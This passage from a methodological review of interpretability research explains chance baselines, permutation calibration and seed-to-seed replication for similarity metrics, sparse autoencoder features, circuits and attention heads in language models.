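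*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) argues that the inputs matter more than the metric. It separates two decisions researchers make before computing any score: which inputs to include, and how to group them into the units whose distances they compare. It proposes judging metrics against an arrangement known independently of the models, such as the acoustic layout of vowels, which researchers can recover from recordings and which differs between languages. Two metrics computed on the same badly chosen inputs can agree and both be misleading, so authors should specify the inputs and their grouping in the same plan as the metrics.

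## Checking similarity scores against null baselines

Similarity scores are rarely zero, even between two unrelated representations or two circuits made of random edges. The null baseline depends on the metric, the number of inputs and often the width of the layers, so a raw score of 0.4 that is strong evidence of similarity in one comparison can be due to chance in another.

### Chance levels

For the nearest-neighbour score mKNN, the chance level follows from counting. With $n$ inputs, each input has $n-1$ possible neighbours. If two representations are unrelated, each of the $k$ neighbours in one has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being among the $k$ neighbours in the other. The expected score is therefore

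$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{mKNN}_k] = \frac{k}{n-1}$$

as Gröger and colleagues prove. With $k=10$ and $n=1{,}024$ this is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, however wide the layers are. In the earlier example with eight inputs and $k=3$, it is 3/7, or 0.43.

Similar counting works for circuits. Two circuits of $k$ edges, each drawn at random from $E$ edges, share $k^2/E$ edges on average. Dividing by the number of distinct edges gives a Jaccard index of about

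$$\frac{k^2/E}{2k - k^2/E} = \frac{k}{2E-k}$$

Two random circuits of 200 edges each, drawn from the 32,491 edges that Mahale counts in GPT-2 small, have an expected overlap of 1.2 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.003. Two random circuits of 10,000 edges each would score 0.18.

Uniform draws probably set this baseline too low, because a circuit-finding method may select certain edges more often regardless of the task. If a method always chose its 200 edges from the same 2,000, two unrelated circuits would score 200/3,800, or 0.05, which is 17 times the uniform baseline. A fairer baseline is the overlap between circuits that the same method finds for unrelated tasks in the same model.

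Chance CKA depends on how the activations spread out. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th main direction of a layer, the layer's effective dimension is

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

$D$ is 100 if the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, and close to 1 if nearly all of it lies along one. Shi and colleagues, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average of linear CKA over all random pairings of the inputs:

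$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{D_A D_B}}{n-1}$$

Two layers with effective dimensions of 100 therefore score about 0.1 by chance on 1,024 inputs, ten times the chance level of mKNN.

Wider layers can have a larger effective dimension, so chance CKA grows roughly as width over sample size, $d/n$. For noise with equal variance in every direction, the formula gives about $d/(n+d)$, which is close to $d/n$ when $d$ is much smaller than $n$.

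| Width $d$ | Chance CKA, 1,024 inputs | Chance CKA, 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

Real layers usually have lower chance scores than this because most of their variance lies in fewer directions. But width also inflates CKA when two representations are related. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two noisy copies of a common signal. If the true CKA is 0.25 and the number of inputs stays fixed, the measured score approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

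Their tests on random data show that other metrics behave differently again.

| Metric | Score for unrelated representations |
|---|---|
| Debiased CKA, which corrects for sample size | 0 on average |
| RSA | Close to 0 |
| Mean CCA | Highest when the width is about equal to the number of inputs |
| PWCCA | Close to its maximum once the width reaches the number of inputs |
| Procrustes similarity | Rises with width |

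The triplet index TSI has a chance level of 0.5, since either item in a triplet is equally likely to be the closer one.

### The best of many comparisons

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models should match, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. This raises the chance level, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one.

Suppose the chance scores for each layer pair average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the pairs were independent and normally distributed, the best of 100 pairs (two models with 10 layers each) would average 0.125. The best of 1,000 pairs (25 layers against 40) would average 0.132. More generally, Gröger and colleagues show that for $M$ layer pairs the expected maximum is at most

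$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ measures its spread and $C$ is a constant. This bound holds even if the pairs are correlated, as neighbouring layers usually are.

Differences in chance CKA between layer pairs can affect the maximum more than noise does. If one pair has a chance CKA of 0.20 and the others 0.10, the maximum will be about 0.20 even without noise. Deeper models have more layers in which this can happen, and they also tend to be wider.

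The same problem affects SAE features. In a layer of width 2,304, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, but the best match between one feature and 73,728 random directions will have a cosine of about 0.09. In a layer of width 100, the best of 3,200 random directions reaches about 0.35. These figures assume evenly spread directions. If the directions cluster, as they may in a real SAE, chance matches will be closer, so a control should draw its random directions from the same distribution as the activations.

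### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Formulas for chance levels depend on the metric and on how researchers preprocess the data. Gröger and colleagues instead measure the chance level directly, with a permutation test that works for any similarity metric.

1. They compute the score $s_{\text{obs}}$ with the inputs correctly paired.
2. They shuffle the rows of one table of activations, so that each input in the first model is paired with a random input in the second. Both representations keep their own geometry and lose only their connection to each other.
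3. They recompute the score and repeat the shuffle $K$ times. They recommend at least 200.
4. They sort all $K+1$ scores, including the observed one, and take the score at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ as the critical value $\tau$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, about 95% of the scores are at or below it.
5. They compute a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at or above } s_{\text{obs}}}{K+1}$$

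6. They rescale the score so that the critical value becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

Suppose the CKA between two layers is 0.60. With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, including the original, and the critical value at the 5% level is the 191st smallest. If this value is 0.45, the calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.27. If no shuffled score reaches 0.60, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, the lowest possible with 200 shuffles.

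A maximum over layers needs a different shuffle test. For each shuffle, the researchers apply the same new order to every layer of the second model, which preserves the correlations between layers. They then recompute the scores for all layer pairs, keep the highest, and compare the observed maximum with these shuffled maxima. If 0.60 was the best of 288 layer pairs and the critical value for the maximum is 0.52, the calibrated score falls to 0.08/0.48, or 0.17. In simulations with unrelated models, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still produced scores that rose with the number of layers.

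The test can also show that a sample is too small. In the earlier example, the eight inputs form two groups of four. About one shuffle in 35 keeps the groups intact or swaps them exactly, which gives a CKA above 0.999, so the observed CKA of 0.9996 is less conclusive than it looks.

Free shuffling is valid only if the inputs are interchangeable. Suppose the inputs are 1,000 tokens from ten documents. Shuffling all the tokens destroys the grouping by document, so two models could beat the baseline merely because both separate the documents. To test for similarity beyond that, researchers should shuffle tokens only within each document.

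### Do vision and language models converge?

Calibration changed the evidence for a prominent claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They reported that more capable language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

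Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, giving 204 model pairs, and took each pair's highest score over all layer pairs, as Huh and colleagues had done. The ratio of width to sample size ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the CKA expected by chance could differ greatly between models. They then measured how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability.

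| Metric | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend weakened substantially for metrics that compare overall geometry but barely changed for metrics that compare neighbours. Video models showed the same pattern. The paper therefore proposes a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near one another.

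Raw similarity scores can be very misleading. In one case, a version of CKA with a very narrow kernel, which responds only to distances between the closest inputs, gave raw scores near 1. After calibration, the scores were about 0, and for most pairs of models they were indistinguishable from chance. The models represented the same inputs as neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours differed from model to model.

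Gröger and colleagues caution that no independent scale exists for how similar two representations really are, so the results can show only whether there is evidence of convergence above chance. They also note that the guarantees assume interchangeable inputs. Although the trend in CKA weakened, all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and mKNN with standard settings.

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that the calibration may have removed the trend in CKA. They argue that the critical value for a maximum follows the layer pair with the highest chance level, which need not be the pair with the highest observed score. If larger models contain a layer with an unusually large effective dimension, that layer raises their critical value even when it isn't in the best-matching pair.

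If the best score rises from 0.30 in a small model to 0.36 in a large one, while the critical value rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the calibrated score falls from 0.22 to 0.20. Shi and colleagues found such reversals in real models. For each family of language models, they measured the rank correlation between model size and linear CKA with vision models, again using the maximum over layers.

| Family | Raw | After calibration |
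|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |

In Pythia, the raw score grew about four times as fast as the critical value, so the trend remained after calibration. In the other families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. When the researchers instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question.

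The reply has weaknesses too. OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1 have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The researchers predicted before the test that Pythia would lose at least 0.10 of its trend, but it did not. The fixed-layer result also depends on preprocessing. With the original preprocessing, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. With plain scaling to length 1, they were −1.00 and −0.92. So the trend in neighbour overlap (mKNN), which both papers treat as more secure, can also reverse.

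The papers also differ on debiased CKA, which should need little calibration because its chance level is already zero. Gröger and colleagues report that its correlation with capability fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed its trend by 0.06 or less in the four model families they studied. The first paper pools all the models and the second follows one family at a time, which may explain the difference, but neither paper establishes that it does.

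The p-value for a maximum is still a valid test of whether the best match is better than chance would produce. But the calibrated maximum is a poor basis for comparing models of different sizes, because it depends on both the strength of the match and the chance level of other layers. Authors making these comparisons should fix the layers in advance and report the raw score and the critical value beside the calibrated score.

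### Which null tests which claim

Shuffling the pairs tests only whether two representations have any relation at all. Other claims need other nulls.

| Null | What it preserves | What it removes | What beating it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs | The geometry of each representation | The link between matching inputs | Some relation exists |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the inputs | What the network learned | Training made a difference |
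| Rotated neurons | All distances and angles | The individual neurons | The neurons themselves are meaningful units |
| Random SAE directions | The model and the size of the SAE | The learned directions | The SAE found better directions than chance |

Two untrained networks may score above the shuffled baseline on ordinary text, because both receive the same tokens and may preserve the differences between them. If two trained models score above this baseline, their similarity could therefore come from the text rather than from anything they learned. Only a comparison with untrained models can distinguish these explanations.

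Rotation tests for what researchers call a privileged basis, which means that the individual neurons carry meaning that other directions in the same space do not. Suppose neuron $a$ responds to weekdays and neuron $b$ to numbers. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new axes:

$$a' = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad\qquad b' = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

After the rotation, each axis responds to both weekdays and numbers. The original neurons are special if people can describe them well but the rotated axes badly, and not if both are equally easy to describe. The test needs a score that treats neurons separately, because rotation doesn't change CKA, Procrustes or mKNN scores.

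### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity appeared related to the photographs. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At a threshold of 5%, 10,000 tests of pure noise produce about 500 false positives.

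Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with the language model BERT. They gave it random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The network had learned nothing, so the information came from the words of the reviews, which a random network passes on in scrambled form.

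The researchers then tested a trained BERT against two baselines on 1,000 sentences. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. No layer was significantly better than 20 copies of the model with random weights, although the later layers tended to have larger effects. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer had to beat every copy to count as significant. The result shows that much of the usual evidence disappears with a better baseline, but it doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

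Some findings still held under the stricter baseline. Probes on the middle layers of the trained model predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, better than probes on the random copies. Probes on the last layers of the language model Pythia-160M also did better than those on random copies at predicting the location of places from their names. In that test the random copies kept the trained word encodings, so the comparison isolated what the later layers had added.

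Méloux and colleagues call such a correction a very low bar. Correcting for multiple tests removes the false positives in the salmon study, but several incompatible explanations may fit a neural network's activations equally well, and comparison with a random network cannot identify the right one.

### SAEs on untrained models

Untrained networks are an especially important control for sparse autoencoders, because the usual evidence for a feature is that a language model can describe it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several controls:

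- models whose weights they had replaced with random values of the same mean and variance, with or without the original token encodings
- Pythia's own weights from before training
- a trained model that received fresh random noise in place of each token's encoding.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE. Another language model wrote a description of each feature from examples and used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature.

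In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The two controls may differ because a random network still gives the same token the same starting vector every time, whereas fresh noise removes that regularity. An SAE can therefore find a feature for one word in the random network, and "active on this word" is an easy description to write and check.

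A second measurement supports this explanation. For each feature, the researchers calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds to a single token has $H=0$, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has $H=3$. In the trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. In the random models, they did not. The trained models had learned something more abstract, but the description score had missed it.

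Heap and colleagues do not rule out that SAEs find things in trained models that they do not find in random ones. The overlap also depended on model size, with random versions of the smallest models scoring clearly lower than trained ones. Randomised models that kept the scale of the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than models with their initial weights did. Authors who use an untrained control should therefore say how they made it and which parts, if any, they left trained.

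### SAEs with random parts

The other way to test an SAE is to keep the trained model and randomise the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 SAE studies, points out that the two controls challenge different sources of apparent interpretability. Randomising the model shows what the text and the architecture can produce without learning, while randomising the SAE shows what a large set of arbitrary directions can produce from a trained model.

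Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three baselines on the language model Gemma-2-2B. The first fixed the encoder at random values, so chance largely decided which inputs activated each feature. The second fixed the decoder at random values, so every feature had a random direction. The third, called soft-frozen, let each decoder direction change during training but kept its cosine similarity with the random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

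The paper's headline comparison makes the baselines look almost as good as fully trained SAEs.

| Test | Baseline | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

But the soft-frozen baseline, which performed best overall, is far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

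$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any perpendicular direction that training chooses. The feature can therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, about 30 times the typical cosine between random directions in that layer. This baseline shows that an SAE can do well without moving far from its starting point. It does not show that random directions do equally well.

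The fully frozen baselines did worse on most tests. In one comparison, a trained SAE explained 85% of the variance in the activations, the soft-frozen version 79%, and the versions with a frozen decoder or encoder about 60%. On fact editing, the trained SAE scored about 0.73 and the frozen versions about 0.6. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7 for accuracy.

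Predicting concepts was the exception. When the test used only the best feature for each concept, an SAE with random decoder directions scored 0.70, the same as a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the SAE's size. With 73,728 features, almost any concept will match some of them by chance, so this test has the same problem as taking the best of many layer pairs.

They also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The paper presents its results as a criticism of current tests, not of SAEs in general, and suggests that new SAE designs should have to beat the frozen baselines by a clear margin.

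### Why beating a weak null shows little

Beating a baseline rules out one explanation for a result, which tells us little if nobody found that explanation plausible. For example, if a probe on BERT's activations beats random guessing on film reviews, we can rule out the idea that the activations contain no information about the reviews, but that was never likely because the reviews were BERT's input.

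With enough data, even a trivial similarity will exceed a weak baseline. For debiased CKA with 1,024 inputs, Shi and colleagues' formula for random pairings implies a standard deviation of 0.0014. A score of 0.005 would be more than three standard deviations above chance, although the two representations would have almost nothing in common. Two random 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small would share five or more edges less than 1% of the time, but if two circuits shared only five, each would still have 195 edges that the other lacked.

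Authors should choose a null that preserves everything except the property they claim, and report how far the score exceeds it. Suppose two trained models have a CKA of 0.60 on the same sentences, well above the critical value of 0.15 from shuffled pairs, but each also has a CKA of 0.50 with an untrained copy of the other. Most of the similarity can then be explained without shared learning. The evidence that both models learned the same structure is the difference between 0.60 and 0.50, and authors need several untrained copies to show that this difference is larger than the variation between copies.

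## Measuring replication across random seeds

A replication rate is the share of repeat runs in which a finding reappears. It is hard to interpret unless researchers say which part of the work they repeated and what they counted as the same finding.

### What a seed can change

| What researchers repeat | What changes | What agreement supports |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model under study | Starting weights, and usually the order of the data | Other models trained in this way have the mechanism |
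| Fine-tuning a finished model | Starting values of any added weights, and often the order of the examples | The fine-tuning method produces the change |
| Training an SAE or similar tool | The tool's starting weights | The feature does not depend on where this SAE started |
| Drawing prompts or control sets | The examples or the random controls | The result does not depend on one draw |
| Scoring | Random choices inside the evaluation | The score is precise |

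Stability at one stage is weak evidence of stability at another. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) measured only scoring noise, by running the same evaluations five times on one finished SAE. On one accuracy test the standard deviation was 0.002, so two scores from single runs would have to differ by about 0.008 to be reliably different. That figure measures how precisely the test scores one SAE, but a retrained SAE could reach the same score with different features. Saadatinia and colleagues used "seed" to mean a new draw of prompts, and Xu used it to mean a new set of control heads.

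### The replication rate

Suppose researchers find feature $f_i$ in one SAE and then train $N$ more. If $g_j^{(k)}$ is the $j$th feature of the $k$th new SAE and $s$ is a similarity score, the replication rate is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j\, s\left(f_i,\, g_j^{(k)}\right) \ge \theta\right\}$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the new SAE contains a match at or above the threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. $N$ excludes the original run because the feature was certain to be there.

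The replication rate depends on the matching rule, the threshold, the number of runs and the denominator. The denominator matters most when researchers summarise a whole SAE. Suppose an SAE with ten features is compared with four further runs. Five features reappear in all four runs, three reappear in two, and two never reappear. The average rate is 65%, while 50% of the features appear in every run, 80% appear in at least one other run, and 20% appear only in the original. Papers have used versions of all four figures.

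### Two to nine SAEs on the same model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

The researchers compared the two SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both runs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two other SAEs, with about 131,000 features each and trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

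Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. With all nine, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the others. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero. If that trend continues, some features will remain unmatched no matter how many seeds are added.

Some of the unmatched features were still meaningful. Features present in more SAEs had more accurate descriptions on average, but an accurate description did not guarantee that a feature would appear in another SAE. For example, one feature found in only a single SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest partner in another SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated.

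Overlap fell when the SAEs had more features and rose with longer training. It also depended on the SAE's design. TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ strongest features on each input, overlapped less across seeds than SAEs trained with the older penalty on total activity. This fits an earlier result in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), where standard SAEs on GPT-2 small learned similar features from different seeds but SAEs trained only to preserve the model's final output did not. That difference suggests that many different sets of features can produce the same output.

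The ranking of designs may not hold outside language models. On the image model DINOv2, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.88 for TopK and 0.75 for the older design, with about 30 active features per input for both.

### Ninety-six SAEs on GPT-2

With only a few runs, researchers can estimate how much two SAEs overlap but not how reliably any single feature reappears. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per input. They searched for each feature of one SAE in the other 95. They counted two features as a match if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and they allowed several features to match the same one.

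The average replication rate was about 0.75, but few features were near that average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Gerasimov and colleagues call these two groups stable and unstable. The unstable group shrank with more training, but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Their comparison of designs shows what stability can cost:

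| SAE design | Active features per input | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Standard | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

A standard SAE has more stable features than a TopK SAE with about the same reconstruction quality, but it uses 91 active features per input instead of 32. Papers that report a replication rate should therefore give the reconstruction quality and the number of active features alongside it.

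The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. Removing unstable features did much less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to account for their being active less often.

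They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable group largely disappeared, although feature descriptions could still score well. Replication therefore distinguished a trained network from a random one. Heap and colleagues had found that description scores often fail to do this.

### Why the percentages do not line up

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) adopted the 0.7 decoder rule for three SAEs on Pythia-70M. With 64 active features, 64% of features matched in both of the other SAEs. This study and the earlier ones measured different quantities, so the 42%, 64% and 75% figures should not be read as progress.

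| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Pythia 160M, MLP output | GPT-2, residual stream | Pythia-70M, residual stream |
| Features per SAE | 32,768 | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Vectors compared | Encoder and decoder | Decoder | Decoder |
| Matching | One to one | Many to one | Many to one |
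| SAEs | 2 | 96 | 3 |
| Result | 42% shared by the pair | Average rate of 75% | 64% in all three |

One-to-one matching probably explains little of the gap. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to it, the set of matched features stayed almost the same, with a Jaccard index of 0.978.

Requiring the encoders to agree can matter far more. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one set, 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the stricter rule that Paulo and Belrose use. The difference may be smaller in language models, where Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated.

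Counting inactive features can also lower the share that replicates. In another of the digit experiments, Jedryszek and Crook found that 12.5% of all features were shared, but 22.5% were shared when they left out features that had collapsed during training. Lim and colleagues found that only 3% of features were stable in SAEs with 256 active features per input. Most features in those SAEs were rarely or never active, and about 16% of the rest were stable.

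The meaning of "stable" depends on the number of runs. In a three-seed study, a feature with a true replication rate of 0.8 has a 64% chance of appearing in both of the other SAEs and so counting as stable. To count as stable among 96 SAEs, it would have to appear in at least 91 of the other 95, which would almost never happen.

### Runs that share more than they should

Measuring a replication rate requires independent runs. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examines a type of SAE whose features must stay close to examples from the data. The SAE's developers reported that it was highly stable, but the paper argues that much of this stability came from the experimental design. The decoders started from the same values in every run, so they could end up similar even if training had not made them converge.

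Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection began from the same random seed. Similarities between those SAEs may therefore come partly from the shared seed.

The three SAE studies in the table gave each SAE new starting weights but kept the order of the training data fixed. Lim and colleagues say this probably makes features easier to match, so the rates might be lower if the data were also reshuffled.

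Chance matches are a smaller concern at this threshold. Lim and colleagues rotated one SAE's decoder at random, which kept its internal geometry but broke any link to the other SAE, and found no match above 0.7. They also checked whether matched features were active on the same tokens. For stable features, the median correlation with the best match was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best.

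### Replication across separately trained models

When researchers retrain the model itself, they first have to decide what would count as the same mechanism. A circuit cannot be identified by its head numbers, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components of two models can correspond:

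- Function: they do the same job.
- Position: they sit at a similar depth.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relations: they connect to other components in similar ways.
- Configuration: they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

A mechanism can replicate in one of these respects and fail in another. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seeds came from PolyPythias, a 2025 collection of 50 training runs by van der Wal and colleagues. Such heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. A single curve fitted to every seed and size explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. The layer containing that head varied much more. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so they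 may function differently in each model.

Earlier studies support similar conclusions. Trott cites Tigges and colleagues (2024) and Rivière and Trott (2025), among others, for evidence that several kinds of circuit start to form between 2 and 10 billion training tokens. Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through training and across model sizes. According to the summary in *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the high-level mechanisms were consistent but the specific neurons were not.

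Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all the heads in a model instead of one type. They trained 50 copies of each of their small models and five of each version of GPT-2 small. They matched each head to the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention pattern, measured by cosine similarity, then averaged the similarities over the copies. In one eight-layer model, the average fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and the dip was larger in deeper models.

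A score of 0.70 may overstate how much two heads have in common. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated patterns have a cosine similarity above zero, and choosing the best-matching head in the layer also raises the score. Bali and colleagues' conclusion that the residual stream is more stable than the heads needs similar caution, because they measured the residual stream with CKA, which has a different chance level.

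Heads in deeper models were clearly more consistent across seeds when the optimiser used decoupled weight decay, which barely changed how well the models predicted text. Two laboratories could therefore get different replication rates for the same architecture if they trained it differently.

### Run-to-run noise in fine-tuning

Researchers often compare a model before and after fine-tuning and attribute the difference to the fine-tuning. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* how much of that difference a second run would reproduce. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on examples of function calling, where a model issues commands to other software. They then linked sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in layers 14 and 22 that were active together, kept the 10,000 strongest links, and measured the distance between sets of links as 1 minus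 their Jaccard index.

The fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 away from the original, and those that differed only in their seed were 0.034 to 0.038 away from each other. The gap between reruns was more than half as large as the apparent change from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still had a detectable effect, because every fine-tuned model was further from the original than any two were from each other. The same held for Llama-3.1-8B.

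A second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Its effects were close to the noise. Three of the four runs were further from the original model than any two runs were from each other after 12 training steps, one was after 29 steps, and three were after 60. An earlier version of the analysis gave counts of zero, two and four, which suggested that the effect grew with training. But Chen and colleagues had built the original model's graph on a different type of GPU from most of the others. Changing the GPU changed a graph about as much as changing the seed did, so they withdrew that interpretation.

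They also proved a limit on what a few reruns can establish. Suppose fine-tuning changes nothing beyond ordinary noise. The original model then behaves like one more run, and any of the $k+1$ models could be the odd one out. The chance that the original is further from every run than any two runs are from each other is at most

$$p = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

With four runs, the limit is 0.2, and reaching 0.05 would take 19 runs. The runs' average distance from the original was 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between runs, but under this assumption even a gap that large cannot lower the limit. The assumption is a simplification because all the runs start from the original.

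Comparing two methods directly gives more evidence for the same number of runs. At 29 steps, all four models with standard fine-tuning were further from the original than all four with DPO. If the methods had the same effect, the chance of two completely separate groups would be at most

$$\frac{2 \times 4! \times 4!}{8!} = \frac{1}{35}$$

or about 0.03.

### How many runs are enough?

If a finding has a true replication rate of $p$, it appears in all of $n$ independent runs with probability $p^n$. The lowest rate still compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the value for which that probability equals 0.05:

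$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs | Lower bound if the finding appears in all | Lower bound if it is absent from one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 29 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Three successes out of three are therefore compatible with a finding that fails in most runs. To claim a rate of at least 0.95, researchers need 59 runs, all successful. The run in which they discovered the finding should not count. If they trained three SAEs and found the feature in the first, they have only two tests, and the lower bound is 0.22.

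The formula applies to a finding chosen before the new runs. Suppose each of 16,384 features has a true replication rate of 0.5. About 2,048 of them will still appear in all three new runs, and a researcher who selects those and calls them fully replicated will be wrong about each one, as a second set of runs would show.

Comparing runs in pairs does not create more evidence. Nine SAEs make 36 pairs, but each SAE is in eight of them, so one unusual run affects eight comparisons.

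Averages can also hide important differences between seeds. Biderman and colleagues point out that averaging over seeds treats the details of each seed as noise. Sometimes those details are the result. If a circuit's faithfulness is 0.9 in three models and 0.1 in two, the average of 0.58 describes none of them, and the models may have learned two different mechanisms. With five or ten runs, authors can report every score.

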